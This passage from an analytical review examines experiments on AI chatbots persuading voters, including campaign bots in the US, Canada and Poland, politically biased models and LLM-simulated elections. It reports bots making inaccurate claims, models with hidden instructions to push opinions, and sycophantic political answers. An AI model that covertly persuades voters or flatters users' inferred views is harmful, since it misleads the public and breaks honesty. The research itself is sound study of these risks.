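However, the instruction forbade rationality, counterevidence, critical thinking and "reason-based persuasion strategies" as well as facts, and a referee called it "extremely lobotomizing". The researchers responded with sample messages, which were coherent but had little content. One compared Carney to a seasoned captain steering a ship and then to a gardener tending the economy. These bots also made fewer attempts to answer objections in advance. The experiment therefore supports the conclusion that reasoned argument with specifics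 works much better than metaphor and warmth, which is broader than the claim that facts persuade.

The bot without personalization had to give generic arguments and pass quickly over whatever the participant wrote. Its effect was 1.6 points smaller than the baseline bot's, with an interval from 6.0 points smaller to 2.9 larger. Personalization is not essential, but it could still contribute several points, given how wide the interval is. The version with no advice on how to persuade tested whether the results depended on a carefully written prompt. Without that advice, the models chose nearly the same approach and were about as persuasive.

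Some of the bots' claims were inaccurate. Another AI model rated the claims' accuracy from 0 to 100, and the pro-Trump bot's claims scored 22.5 points lower than the pro-Harris bot's. The bots for right-leaning candidates were also less accurate in Canada and Poland, by about 5 and 6 points. *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* reports no association between accuracy and persuasion, although the experiments did not vary accuracy at random. David Rand, one of the senior researchers, said in remarks carried by The Good Men Project that arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission.

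### Three outcomes side by side

All the figures below are differences between the two opposing bots, with 95% confidence intervals. The Canadian and Polish columns use the baseline prompt.

| Outcome | United States | Canada | Poland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate preference (points) | 2.9 (2.0 to 3.7) | 10.0 (7.5 to 12.6) | 9.9 (6.7 to 13.2) |
| Stated vote for Harris, Carney or Trzaskowski (pp) | 3.1 (1.7 to 4.4) | 8.4 (5.1 to 11.8) | 9.5 (4.5 to 14.4) |
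| Stated vote for Trump, Poilievre or Nawrocki (pp) | 2.2 (1.0 to 3.4) | 9.8 (6.7 to 12.9) | 6.3 (2.2 to 10.3) |
| Turnout intention, supporters of Harris, Carney or Trzaskowski (points) | 2.1 (1.1 to 3.1) | 0.5 (−1.7 to 2.7) | 4.4 (1.0 to 7.8) |
| Turnout intention, supporters of Trump, Poilievre or Nawrocki (points) | 2.2 (0.9 to 3.5) | 1.6 (−0.9 to 4.0) | −2.0 (−6.1 to 2.0) |

The rough match between preference and stated vote choice in the American experiment also appears in Canada and, less closely, in Poland.

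The size of the effect also depends on the comparison. The 3.06 pp for Harris is the difference between people who talked to the pro-Harris bot and those who talked to the pro-Trump bot. Among people who talked to the pro-Harris bot, the share who said they would vote for her rose by 2.13 pp from before the chat to after it. Most of the remaining 0.9 pp comes from the other group, where her share fell. The corresponding figures for Trump are 2.22 and 1.41 pp. The before-to-after changes are a better guide to what a campaign's own bot might achieve, though answers can drift between two askings even without persuasion.

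In Poland, many participants who preferred Nawrocki to Trzaskowski did not plan to vote for him in the first round. About 44 percent of the sample leaned towards Nawrocki over Trzaskowski on the scale. After the chats, however, only about 13 percent of those who talked to the pro-Trzaskowski bot and 20 percent of those who talked to the pro-Nawrocki bot said they would vote for Nawrocki in the first round, after adjustment for earlier answers. Many who preferred him to Trzaskowski planned to vote for another candidate on the right. In one conversation, the bot told a participant that one such rival, Braun, might say similar things about immigration but lacked the support to change anything. Someone convinced by this argument would switch votes without changing their preference between Nawrocki and Trzaskowski.

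Lin and colleagues also asked how people would vote in a runoff between Trzaskowski and Nawrocki. The effects were larger there, at 11.4 percentage points for Trzaskowski and 13.3 for Nawrocki, probably because anyone who changes their preference between the two in a runoff also changes their vote.

### Counting switchers

The effects on stated vote choice involve few people. In the American experiment, 1,174 participants talked to the pro-Harris bot, so a rise of 2.13 percentage points is a net gain of about 25 people. Another 1,132 participants talked to the pro-Trump bot, with a net gain of about 16.

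Put another way, the bots won over one in 21 people for Harris and one in 35 for Trump. These rates are higher than 2.13 and 1.41 percent, apparently because they exclude people who already planned to vote for the bot's candidate. Roughly half of the pro-Harris bot's listeners already planned to vote for her, which leaves about 595 people. One in 21 of them is 28, so if Harris gained 28 voters and lost three, her net gain was 25. About 680 of the pro-Trump bot's listeners did not already plan to vote for Trump. One in 35 of them is 19 or 20, which fits a net gain of 16 if he lost three or four voters.

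By this count, a switcher is anyone who named the candidate after the chat but not before it. Some had previously named the rival candidate, but others may have named a third party, said they would not vote, or chosen "prefer not to say". The count also has no comparison group, so it includes people who would have changed their answer without the chat.

A referee of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* worried about moves from 100 to 98 on the preference scale, and asked how many people's preference crossed 50 and which arguments moved them. The researchers replied with results on stated vote choice instead, including effects of about 10 percentage points among people in Canada and Poland who did not initially support the bot's candidate. Moves from 100 to 98 can't explain those effects, but the results don't show how the conversations that changed a vote differed from the others.

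Science News concluded that the American bots seldom changed how people planned to vote. It quoted the political scientist Lisa Argyle as saying that a bot "shifts how warmly you feel" about the opposing candidate. Any such shift did not extend to the candidate's party, and Americans felt almost the same about each party whichever bot they had talked to. In Canada, however, feelings towards the Liberals moved by 2 points and towards the Conservatives by 4.

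### Turnout intention and its ceiling

The median American participant put their chance of voting at 100, the maximum, before the chat began, so at least half the sample could not report an increase afterward.

Suppose a bot would add 10 points to every answer if the scale allowed it. Of ten supporters, six start at 100, the top of the scale, two at 90 and two at 60. The six cannot go higher, the other four gain 10 points each, and the average rises by 4. That average understates the bot's effect on the four whose answers could rise, and it would do so even if the bot had made the other six more determined to vote.

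The American results follow this pattern. Among Trump supporters who started below 100, those who talked to the pro-Trump bot ended 4.0 points higher than those who talked to the pro-Harris bot. Among those who started at 100, the gap was 0.8 points. For Harris supporters, the corresponding gaps were 5.2 and 0.5 points. People who started at 100 could not go higher, so the small gaps among them must mean that those who talked to their own side's bot fell by less than those who talked to the other side's.

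The attempt to discourage voting had no visible effect. Trump supporters' intention to vote rose by 0.2 points after a chat with the pro-Harris bot, and Harris supporters' rose by 0.4 points after a chat with the pro-Trump bot. Both changes were well within the range expected by chance. The effects in the table come from participants who already supported the bot's candidate and became somewhat more likely to say they would vote.

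Evidence of mobilization is weak outside the United States. Neither Canadian bot had a clear effect. In Poland, the baseline bot for Trzaskowski raised his supporters' turnout intention by 4.4 points compared with the bot for Nawrocki. The other three prompts kept the instruction to encourage voting but each removed one element: facts, personalization or persuasion advice. Under all three, the difference was close to zero, so the baseline effect may well have been partly due to chance.

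Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in *Nature*, write that the chatbots were better at persuading opponents than at mobilizing supporters. The results are consistent with this, but the comparison is uneven because opponents could still move up most of the preference scale, while at least half of the supporters had already given the highest possible answer on turnout.

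The two kinds of effect also count differently in an election. A Trump voter who switches to Harris changes the margin by two votes, because Trump loses one and Harris gains one. A Harris supporter who votes instead of staying home changes it by one. Stated vote choice mixes the two effects, since the question let people say they would not vote. A person who goes from "would not vote" to "Harris" raises her share even if they preferred her all along.

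In Lin and colleagues' American data, the bots changed preference mostly among opponents of the candidate they promoted, yet they raised the stated vote for that candidate by about the same amount among supporters and opponents. Lin and colleagues suggest that persuasion produced the change among opponents and mobilization the change among supporters. This explanation is plausible, but they arrived at it after seeing the results.

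### Which analyses were planned

Researchers preregister a study by filing their planned analyses before they see the data, which prevents them from trying many analyses and reporting the one that worked. In the American experiment, Lin and colleagues preregistered analyses of candidate preference and turnout intention. They later added an analysis of stated vote choice, which they label exploratory. They also decided later to split participants by whether their initial turnout intention was 100.

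In the supplement, the researchers label the analyses of stated vote choice in Canada and Poland as preregistered, but they told the referees that preference was the only preregistered primary outcome. Both statements can be true if vote choice was a secondary outcome. However, the researchers describe the Polish runoff analysis as exploratory in the text and preregistered in the tables. It is safest to treat only the preference results as confirmed. The American result on vote choice is less secure taken alone, but effects were similar and larger in two later experiments, so it is unlikely to be a product of selective analysis.

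One referee of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* objected that the supplement contained more than 40 statistical models, some of which would look significant by chance. The researchers first replied that they had only one or two main hypotheses per experiment. When the referee persisted, they calculated q-values, which are used to limit the expected share of false positives among the results counted as findings. The main results held, but there was no longer convincing evidence that strong opponents and strong supporters of the psychedelics measure moved by different amounts, and the researchers removed their discussion of that difference.

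### Volunteers and drop-outs

The referees also asked whether people who join survey panels and agree to talk to an AI are unusually easy for it to persuade. The researchers conceded that they might be and added a warning to the article. In exploratory analyses, effects were larger among people who trusted AI more and smaller among people who were more involved in politics. If volunteers for a chatbot study trust AI more than other voters do, the estimates are too high for the electorate. They may also be too high for people who would seek out a candidate's chatbot, since they are probably more political than average. The samples differed from their electorates in other ways too. For example, about 56 percent of the Polish participants preferred Trzaskowski to Nawrocki, who won the runoff.

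Drop-out was higher than in the British policy experiments. Among people who completed the opening questions, 6 percent in the United States and nearly 10 percent in Canada did not finish the study. In Poland, 11 percent of those who started dropped out. A referee asked when people dropped out of the chat, but the software had saved only complete conversations. The researchers replied that the two bots in each experiment had lost similar proportions of people. Similar losses could still bias the results if one bot drove away Harris supporters and the other Trump supporters. A large bias of this kind is unlikely, because the remaining groups were similar in their starting preferences and on nearly every other measure. The results still describe only people who were willing to finish.

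### From a stated vote to a vote

The referees' last major objection was that the study recorded no behavior, such as actual turnout or donations. In reply, the researchers cited their precautions against influencing the election and agreed that later work should measure behavior.

The researchers asked Americans a question that began "Imagine if the 2024 Presidential Election were today". Participants answered it at least two months before the election, minutes after hearing one side's case and without hearing a reply from the other. By November they had been through the rest of the campaign, and the researchers had told them that the bot's messages were not impartial advice. The effects were weaker in a follow-up about a month after the chats.

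People who change their minds after a short chat may care less about the election than others and be less likely to vote. If a chatbot leads 25 more people to say they will vote for a candidate, and 70 percent of them vote, the candidate gains at most 17 or 18 votes.

Electoral systems add a further step between persuading a voter and changing who wins. Canadians elect a local member of parliament, not a prime minister, so the Canadian question asked which party's candidate people would choose in their own district and named the party leader. A voter who has come to like Carney more may still prefer the sitting Conservative member. In the United States, a new Harris voter in California had no influence on who became president, while one in Pennsylvania might have. The US experiment recruited people nationally and counted them equally.

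## Hypothetical votes after conversations with politically biased models

Unlike the bots in the campaign experiments, ordinary chatbots have no instructions to persuade people, but their answers may still favor one side. Researchers have tested whether this bias is enough to persuade people. They usually measure the outcome as a hypothetical choice, such as a vote inferred from survey answers or a division of imaginary public money.

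### Biden, Trump and three opinionated models

For *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) recruited 935 registered American voters from an online panel in May and June 2024, while Joe Biden was still the presumptive Democratic nominee. In five exchanges, 695 of them discussed Biden and Trump with one of three models (Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B or GPT-4 Turbo), while the other 240 wrote down their own thoughts. Before and after the task, all participants divided 100 percent between the two candidates according to how far they leaned towards each. This measure is equivalent to the candidate preference scale, since a 70–30 split for Biden corresponds to 70 on a scale from 0 (Trump) to 100 (Biden).

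The models leaned towards Biden. In a separate test, 18 models each cast 100 simulated votes, and 16 of them chose Biden every time. To measure the lean in the conversations, the researchers had Claude 3 Opus rate how far each model's text supported either candidate. All three models favored Biden even when they talked to Trump supporters, Llama 3 most strongly and GPT-4 least. They favored him more in chats with Biden supporters, who had explained their preference at the start, so part of a model's lean may be a response to its audience. In a related study, *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), researchers asked models which answer a questioner wanted to hear, without describing the questioner. The models named the option Democrats prefer 75 percent of the time and the one Republicans prefer 11 percent.

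The three models had no instruction to persuade, but they had to include their subjective thoughts on the candidates' policies in every reply and keep this requirement secret. An ordinary chatbot might only set out both sides.

After the chats, the average lean towards Biden rose from 50.8 to 52.4 percent. It rose from 8.1 to 10.6 percent among Trump supporters and from 50 to 54.2 among people with no preference. Biden supporters stayed at 93.1, but about 80 percent of them had started at 100 and could not go higher.

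In the abstract of the published version, Potter and colleagues emphasize that about 20 percent of Trump supporters lowered their support for him. These 58 people, out of 312, went from 84 percent for Trump to 68 percent on average, and most of them still preferred him. Another 15 Trump supporters moved further towards him, and some of those complained that the AI was biased.

### From a divided 100 percent to a vote margin

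To turn these answers into votes, Potter and colleagues counted anyone above 50 percent for Biden as a Biden voter (+1) and anyone above 50 percent for Trump as a Trump voter (−1). People at exactly 50 counted as 0. Their figures are enough to reconstruct every change of vote:

| Before the chat | Biden after | No preference after | Trump after | Total before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden | 312 | 5 | 0 | 317 |
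| No preference | 16 | 48 | 2 | 66 |
| Trump | 5 | 8 | 299 | 312 |
| Total after | 333 | 61 | 301 | 695 |

The margin is Biden's votes minus Trump's, divided by everyone in the group:

before: (317 − 312) ÷ 695 = 0.7 percent

after: (333 − 301) ÷ 695 = 4.6 percent

Biden's lead therefore grew by 27 votes, from 5 to 32. People who had no preference before the chat accounted for 14 of the 27, although they made up less than a tenth of the group. Trump supporters who moved to no preference added 8, and the five who switched to Biden added two each, or 10. The five Biden supporters who became undecided reduced the lead by 5. Of the 36 people who changed their vote, only five switched from one candidate to the other.

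Biden's share rose by 2.3 percentage points and Trump's fell by 1.6, which accounts for the 3.9-point change in the margin. Biden's gain is close to the 2.1-point rise for Harris after chats with the bot that Lin and colleagues instructed to promote her. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because Lin and colleagues asked people how they would vote, whereas Potter and colleagues inferred it from the split.

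How undecided people are counted makes little difference to the result. If they are excluded, the margin goes from 0.8 to 5.0 percent. Potter and colleagues also tried counting people with weak preferences as undecided, since such people sometimes don't vote. With everyone between 40 and 60 percent counted as undecided, the margin went from 0.3 to 3.7. With everyone between 30 and 70, it went from 0.7 to 4.0. The result also doesn't depend on tiny movements across the midpoint. The 16 people who went from no preference to Biden ended at 68 percent for him on average.

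### What the quotas do

Potter and colleagues filled their sample by quota, with 30 percent Republicans, 30 percent Democrats and 40 percent independents, to match the American public. The near-tie at the start largely reflects this recruitment. The size of the change also depends on the mix of people, because the three groups moved by different amounts. The margin shifted towards Biden by 21.2 points among people with no preference and by 5.8 among Trump supporters, and it shifted away from him by 1.6 among Biden supporters. Applying those rates to other electorates gives different results:

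| Starting mix (Biden / no preference / Trump, percent) | Change in margin (points) |
|---|---|
| 46 / 9 / 45 (the sample) | +3.9 |
| 48 / 4 / 48 | +2.9 |
| 40 / 20 / 40 | +5.9 |
| 60 / 5 / 35 | +2.1 |
| 35 / 5 / 60 | +4.0 |

The same conversations would thus have about twice the effect in an electorate with many undecided voters as in one with few. These figures assume that undecided survey panelists respond like undecided voters elsewhere. They are also based on 66 people, and the estimate of 21.2 has a 95% interval from roughly 10 to 33.

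### Is writing a fair comparison?

The 3.9-point change compares people's answers before and after the chats, without a control group. A separate regression on the 0 to 100 scale compares the chats with the writing group, adjusting for first answers. Relative to writing, the chats moved people towards Biden by 1.7 points with Claude 3 (interval 0.4 to 3.1), 1.5 points with Llama 3 (0.2 to 2.9) and 2.3 points with GPT-4 (0.9 to 3.7). The average of the three is slightly more than the raw rise of 1.6 points, which implies that the writing group drifted a little towards Trump. Ordinary drift between the first and second answers is therefore a poor explanation for the result.

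The writing task is a good control for some influences. The control group explained their preference and then gave their thoughts on the candidates' economic, health, immigration and foreign policies, so they also spent time thinking about both candidates and answered the same question twice. But they received no replies or new information. The comparison therefore measures the effect of the whole conversation and can't isolate the effect of the model's political lean. A balanced chatbot conversation that gave Trump supporters a few facts in Biden's favor might have had as large an effect.

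The differences between the models don't show whether their lean towards Biden caused the shifts in opinion. GPT-4 leaned least towards Biden but had the largest estimated effect, although the three estimates are too close to rank. Among people with no preference, replies that favored Biden more strongly were associated with larger shifts towards him. Among Trump supporters, Llama 3, the most pro-Biden model, moved opinion by only 0.8 points, compared with 3.5 for Claude 3 and 3.3 for GPT-4. A stronger design would give some participants the same model with balanced instructions and others a version that leaned towards Trump.

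Potter and colleagues collected 300 of the chat responses on May 17 to 19 and 450 on June 21, but 200 of the 250 writing responses on June 6 and 7. Most participants therefore cannot have been randomly assigned to chat or write. A New York jury convicted Trump of 34 felonies on May 30, between the first chats and the first writing sessions, which may have changed how firmly people held their views. The groups were nonetheless similar on almost every measure taken beforehand. The researchers later discarded 7 percent of the chat responses and 4 percent of the written ones, for reasons such as repeated attempts and suspected bots.

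### Reading the margin as a forecast

Potter and colleagues simulated an election that never took place because Biden withdrew on July 21, 2024. Even if he had stayed in the race, the 4.6 percent margin could not have served as a forecast without much more work.

The change in the margin is fairly precise, with an interval from about 1.9 to 5.9 points, because each person serves as their own comparison. The margin itself is much less certain. Even in a random sample of 695 people, it would have an error of about 7 points either way, so a 4.6-point lead in the sample could easily be a deficit in the population, and this was a quota sample from a survey panel. A forecast would need a sample of likely voters, with enough of them in swing states, and a question that allowed for other candidates and for not voting.

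It would also need the share of voters who have such a conversation. If 5 percent did and responded in the same way, the national margin would move by about 0.2 points at most.

Potter and colleagues suggest that their result could be a lower bound, since many participants wanted to keep talking and longer use might have a larger effect. But a 2026 field experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, suggests that repetition may add little.

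### Models made partisan on purpose

Researchers can test whether a model's political lean matters by assigning the lean at random. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2025) did this with 299 Americans, half Republicans and half Democrats. Hidden text added to each message made GPT-3.5 liberal, conservative or neutral, and participants did not know that the model might be biased. They had to send at least three messages and sent about five on average.

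In one task, people learned about obscure political subjects from the model. Some subjects usually attract conservative support, such as covenant marriage (a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve). Others usually attract liberal support, such as the Lacey Act of 1900, a wildlife law. On the liberal subjects, the odds of a more conservative shift were about four times as high with the conservative model as with the neutral model, and the effect was strong in both parties. The liberal model had no additional effect, because the neutral model had already moved people in a liberal direction. A "neutral" chatbot can therefore be a misleading baseline. A control group that had no conversation would have helped to show how far the neutral model itself shifted opinions.

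The second task put participants in the position of a mayor with money left to distribute among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They proposed a division, received the model's feedback, discussed it and then submitted a final budget. These are the average changes where the model's politics opposed the participant's, in percentage points of the budget:

| Area | Democrats with the conservative model | Republicans with the liberal model |
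|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |

In both cases, about 8.4 percent of the budget moved from areas that the participant's own party tends to favor to areas that the other party tends to favor. The four rows are not independent, since money added to one area has to come from another. They show changes from before the conversation to after it. Compared with the neutral model, the shifts in education were clear in both groups, but the Democrats' shift in public safety and the Republicans' shift in veterans' services could be due to chance.

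These shifts are large, but the task made them easy to produce. Participants had no long-held views on how to divide an imaginary city's budget, and 48 percent of them asked the model for its opinion. Accepting its suggestions does not necessarily mean that their politics changed. The task is closer to the work of an official who uses an AI assistant than to voting. The final budget also reflects even a small change of mind, which might not change a vote.

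Just over half of the people with a biased model noticed the bias, and they were persuaded about as much as those who didn't. Fisher and colleagues warn that this comparison was not randomized and may have been too small to detect a difference. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) ran a more direct test on 2,144 people who discussed political misconceptions with a model. Warning randomly chosen participants that the model was biased towards the other party reduced its persuasive effect by 23 to 28 percent. Being told about a bias may reduce persuasion more than noticing it does, or the smaller study may have missed the effect.

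### Models left to behave naturally

Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing an ordinary chatbot in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*. They had 43 models answer survey questions on public policy, then picked the most liberal and most conservative models on each of four subjects (gun control, immigration, policing and taxes). 1,523 Americans then considered one proposal on each subject. For each proposal, the researchers randomized whether a participant talked to a model for three minutes and what instructions the model had. Some models were told to argue one side, while others were told only to stay on the subject and behave naturally. Participants then chose "support" or "oppose".

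The models instructed to argue had a clear effect, 10.6 percentage points larger than that of the natural models, which had no detectable effect. The estimated difference between the liberal and conservative natural models was −0.2 points, slightly in the opposite direction to the one expected. A balanced chatbot gave much the same results as no conversation, unlike the neutral model in the experiment by Fisher and colleagues.

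This result is weaker evidence against Potter and colleagues than it first appears. Aldahoul and colleagues report that their interval excludes the smallest effect they had decided in advance to treat as meaningful, but on an evenly divided question that effect is a gap of about 11 percentage points between opposing models. The interval is consistent with a gap of roughly 4 points. It is also consistent with the natural models moving people up to about 5 points in a liberal direction compared with no advocacy, which is larger than Biden's 2.3-point gain in the earlier experiment.

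The natural models may also have shown little of their measured lean. Only 50 percent of their conversations ended on the side that the survey answers predicted, compared with 60 percent for models told to argue. If a model picks a side when forced to on a questionnaire, but gives a balanced account when a person asks an open question, its questionnaire score predicts its influence poorly. This could explain why the two studies' results differ, since Potter and colleagues required an opinion in every reply. The experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure, including the models, the length of the chats and whether the choice was between candidates or policies.

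### Elections with invented candidates

Biden and Trump were difficult subjects for an experiment because nearly everyone already had an opinion of them. Political scientists have long avoided this problem by running mock elections with invented candidates. In the version that Richard Lau and David Redlawsk developed, participants follow a simulated campaign on a computer. Headlines about the candidates' policies, backgrounds and endorsements scroll down the screen, and participants open the ones they want to read before the headlines disappear. The software records what each person reads and in what order, and participants vote at the end of the campaign.

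Studies of language models do not seem to have used this method with human voters. *PoliticalSim* (2026) includes hypothetical elections, but models cast the votes. Fisher and colleagues came closer by choosing topics that participants knew little about beforehand, but the participants did not choose between candidates.

A mock election with a chatbot among the sources would record votes directly, so researchers would not have to infer them from how participants split 100 percent between candidates. Participants could choose whether to consult the chatbot, so the experiment would measure some of the exposure that other designs fix in advance. Because the researchers would write each candidate's record, they could identify every false statement about it. They could also swap the candidates' names and policies at random. The model would have learned nothing about the invented politicians in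 training, so any lean would have to come from the policies or the party label. Researchers could also check whether people who used the chatbot were more or less likely to choose the candidate closest to their own views, which cannot be determined from a shift in the margin.

The effects would probably be larger than in a real presidential race, because someone who first heard of a candidate half an hour ago has little other information to weigh against what the chatbot tells them. The method would be a better guide to local contests and primaries, where many voters start with almost as little information.

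## Simulated elections in which the voters are language models

In some mock elections, language models play every part, including the voters. The researcher writes a persona for each voter, usually a short description with an age, an occupation, a home state and some political views. A model receives the persona in its prompt and answers as that person. Other models play the candidates. Candidates and voters post messages and reply to one another, the software polls the voters during the campaign, and each voter picks a candidate at the end.

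Running a simulated election costs far less than recruiting thousands of people. Researchers can also rerun the same election with one thing changed, which no real election allows. They can test lies and invented scandals without exposing anyone to them.

### Eleven elections on a copy of Twitter

*ElecTwit* (Bao, 2026) had two candidates compete for 16 voters on an imitation of X (formerly Twitter). The voters were run on eight models. Each voter and candidate received random scores from −100 to 100 on six political subjects, such as economic policy and immigration, and on five personality traits. The two candidates had to have nearly opposite scores. Each simulated day had nine hourly rounds in which voters and candidates could post, reply and like, with messages limited to 280 characters. They kept diaries, which served as their memory from one day to the next. Another model wrote news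 items, and on days 4 and 8 it invented a scandal about whichever candidate was ahead. Voters could vote or abstain at the end of each day but had to choose a candidate after the last day.

A model counts as more persuasive if it wins more elections as a candidate. Bao ran 11 elections in two sets of six, with one election belonging to both sets. In the first set, the backgrounds stayed the same while the pair of candidates changed, and each of three models ran in four elections. Gemini 2.5 Flash won all four of its elections, GPT-4.1 mini won two and Claude 3.5 Haiku won none. In the second set, Gemini faced GPT-4.1 mini every time, with new random backgrounds for each election. Gemini won two, tied two and lost two.

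If every contest in the first set were a coin toss, a given model would win all four with this probability:

(1/2)⁴ = 1/16, or about 6 percent

But nobody had singled out Gemini beforehand, and a sweep by either of the other models would have looked just as impressive. Two models can't both win all their contests, because they meet each other, so the three models' chances of a sweep can be added. If the models were equally persuasive, the chance of a sweep by any one of them would be 3/16, or about 19 percent.

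Even this calculation overstates the evidence for Gemini, because it treats the four contests as independent. They shared a single electorate of 16, so any quirk of those voters that favored Gemini's style would have counted four times. The second set is a better test, and Gemini did worse in it than two wins in six suggests. One of those wins must be the election that belongs to both sets, since Gemini won every contest in the first. In the five new electorates, it won once, tied twice and lost twice. Bao concedes that the sweep could be chance but still reads the two sets together as a sign of superior ability, which the second set doesn't support. A model that truly won 60 percent of its contests would need about 200 independent elections before a researcher could reliably distinguish its record from chance.

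Gemini's wins also have other possible explanations. Gemini wrote the news in every election, including the scandals. It also produced the most text that a separate model labeled as persuasive, which Bao attributes mainly to how active Gemini was. The 125,254 labels on 43,037 messages, an average of almost three per message, can't show why Gemini won because they record which techniques the models used, not whether any vote changed as a result.

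The simulated voters differed from real ones in ways that matter for persuasion. On average, their political and personality scores were hardly any closer to their chosen candidate's than to a random stranger's. Real voters mostly choose the party nearest their own views, and a campaign has to overcome that preference. In some runs, the simulated voters became fixated on "ink", which apparently meant signed policy documents, and "no ink, no vote" became a rallying cry.

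### Reproducing a real result

A simulation can be checked against the result of a real election. *FlockVote* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) simulated 1,000 voters in each of the seven swing states of the 2024 US presidential election. The voters' race, sex, age, occupation, industry, education and religion were drawn from census and religious statistics, and the voters were given short summaries of each candidate's position on the economy, immigration and abortion. They did not talk to one another, and each stated a probability of voting for Trump, for Harris, or for neither. The simulation predicted the right winner in six states and missed Nevada by 0.17 percentage points.

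Getting six of the seven swing states right is less impressive than answering six of seven unrelated questions correctly. Trump won all seven states, and swing states tend to move together, so a simulation with a slight overall lean towards Trump would get most of them right. The predicted margins were also less accurate than the predicted winners. In a smaller test in Georgia with the same model, Trump led by 10 points, but he won the state by about 2.

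The lean came from the choice of model. Zhou and colleagues used the April 2024 version of Alibaba's Qwen-Max. Given the same information about Georgia, the September version put Harris ahead by 16 points, and she stayed ahead even when the prompt was slanted in Trump's favor. Zhou and colleagues call their choice of version "fortuitous". They also tried eight neutral descriptions of the campaign in Pennsylvania, and Harris's support ranged from 36.2 to 58.6 percent depending on the wording. Some voters switched candidates when only the order of the names in the answer format changed. The bots in the real campaign experiments produced gaps of 3 to 10 points, and differences in wording alone could easily hide an effect of that size.

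Whether more detailed personas make a simulated election more accurate depends on where the detail comes from. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, generated about a million personas at several levels of detail. The simplest contained only census facts such as age, sex, race and state. In the others, a model added income and occupation, then political views and hobbies, or wrote a free description of the person. The census-only personas came closest to the real 2024 result. Each increase in model-written detail moved the simulated vote to the left, and in one test with Llama 3.1 70B every state voted Democratic. The same drift appeared for 2016 and 2020, even though the model had probably seen those results in training. The added detail reflects the model's own idea of a typical person, which Li and colleagues found to be increasingly cheerful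 and progressive. In the FlockVote simulation, by contrast, adding religion from real statistics moved the vote towards the Republicans and closer to the polls.

Some simulations use the previous election's results as an input. *PoliticalSim*, which covers elections in seven countries, gives its simulated voters each party's national vote share at the previous election and scales their habitual party loyalties towards those shares. Most parties' support changes only moderately between elections, so a simulation that starts from the last result should come fairly close to the next one.

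### Vote shares and responses to persuasion

Simulated voters could match an election result perfectly without responding to persuasion as people do. A persuasion effect is a difference between two vote shares, so matching a single vote share does not test it. For example, a program that looked up each voter's age, race, religion and state and returned the way such people voted last time could reproduce vote shares very well, but no argument would change the votes it returned.

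A simulation can get the level of an outcome right and the effect of a treatment wrong, or the reverse. Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, demonstrated this with two field experiments on COVID-19 vaccination, in Sweden and rural Ghana, where official records showed who got vaccinated. In Sweden, a payment of 200 kronor raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points among the participants held out for testing. Four models trained on related studies predicted effects of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points.

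The researchers then trained the models on a fifth of the participants from the trial itself. The models' vaccination rates now mostly matched the real ones to within sampling error, which would count as success in an election simulation. But their estimates of the payment's effect were still only 1.6 to 2.8 points. In the fifth used for training, the payment group's vaccination rate happened to be just 1.6 points above the control group's, and the models had largely reproduced that gap, including its chance error. Across the five Swedish treatments, the models were about as accurate as a guess that no treatment had any effect. Batistoni and colleagues studied vaccination rather than voting, but a simulated electorate trained on polls could fail in the same way.

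A simulation can also rank effects correctly but get their sizes wrong. Shirani and Bayati (2025), in *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents*, built a simulator called LLM-SocioPol to replicate an experiment on 61 million Facebook users. In the original, a reminder to vote raised recorded turnout by about 0.4 percentage points when it showed which friends had voted, and a plain reminder had no detectable effect. The simulation used 20,000 artificial users with census profiles and a real network of Twitter connections. In it, the social message raised turnout by 5.6 percent and the plain one by 1.2 percent.

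Part of the excess may come from differences in exposure. Facebook users saw the message on one day, while doing other things, whereas the simulated users saw it every time they logged in, immediately before being asked whether they would vote. The match in the pattern is also weaker evidence because the Facebook study is well known, and the GPT-4.1 models that played the users had probably learned its conclusion.

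### The same persuaders with people and with models

The most direct comparison of human and simulated participants is in a risk report from Shanghai AI Lab, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). In the human part, 8,913 people rated statements from 1 to 10 on subjects such as nuclear power and self-driving cars, then talked with a model instructed to move them to the opposite side. In the simulated part, OpenAI's o4-mini replaced the human participants, with starting opinions drawn from theirs. Nine models acted as persuaders in both parts. The table gives the share of conversations that ended with movement in the intended direction.

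| Persuader | People moved (%) | Simulated voters moved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 63.1 | 93.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58.3 | 88.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.4 | 85.6 |
| o4-mini | 54.3 | 54.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.1 | 87.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 47.2 | 61.8 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 47.2 | 66.4 |
| GPT-4o | 43.5 | 89.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 41.1 | 49.1 |

The simulated voters were much easier to move, at 75 percent on average against 51 percent for people. This excess ranges from 0.4 percentage points for o4-mini to 46 for GPT-4o, so no single correction would work, although the report concludes that models could still stand in for people once researchers correct for it. GPT-4o ranks second-best at persuading simulated voters but second-worst at persuading people. The two rankings correlate at about 0.5, which with only nine models is compatible with anything from no relation to a very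 close one.

The comparison also has no control groups, so none of these percentages measures a persuasion effect. With Qwen as the persuader, 41 percent of people moved towards the intended side and about 28 percent moved away from it, which suggests that much of the movement towards it may be noise too. The 2026 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* nevertheless scores ten newer models on how well they persuade other models.

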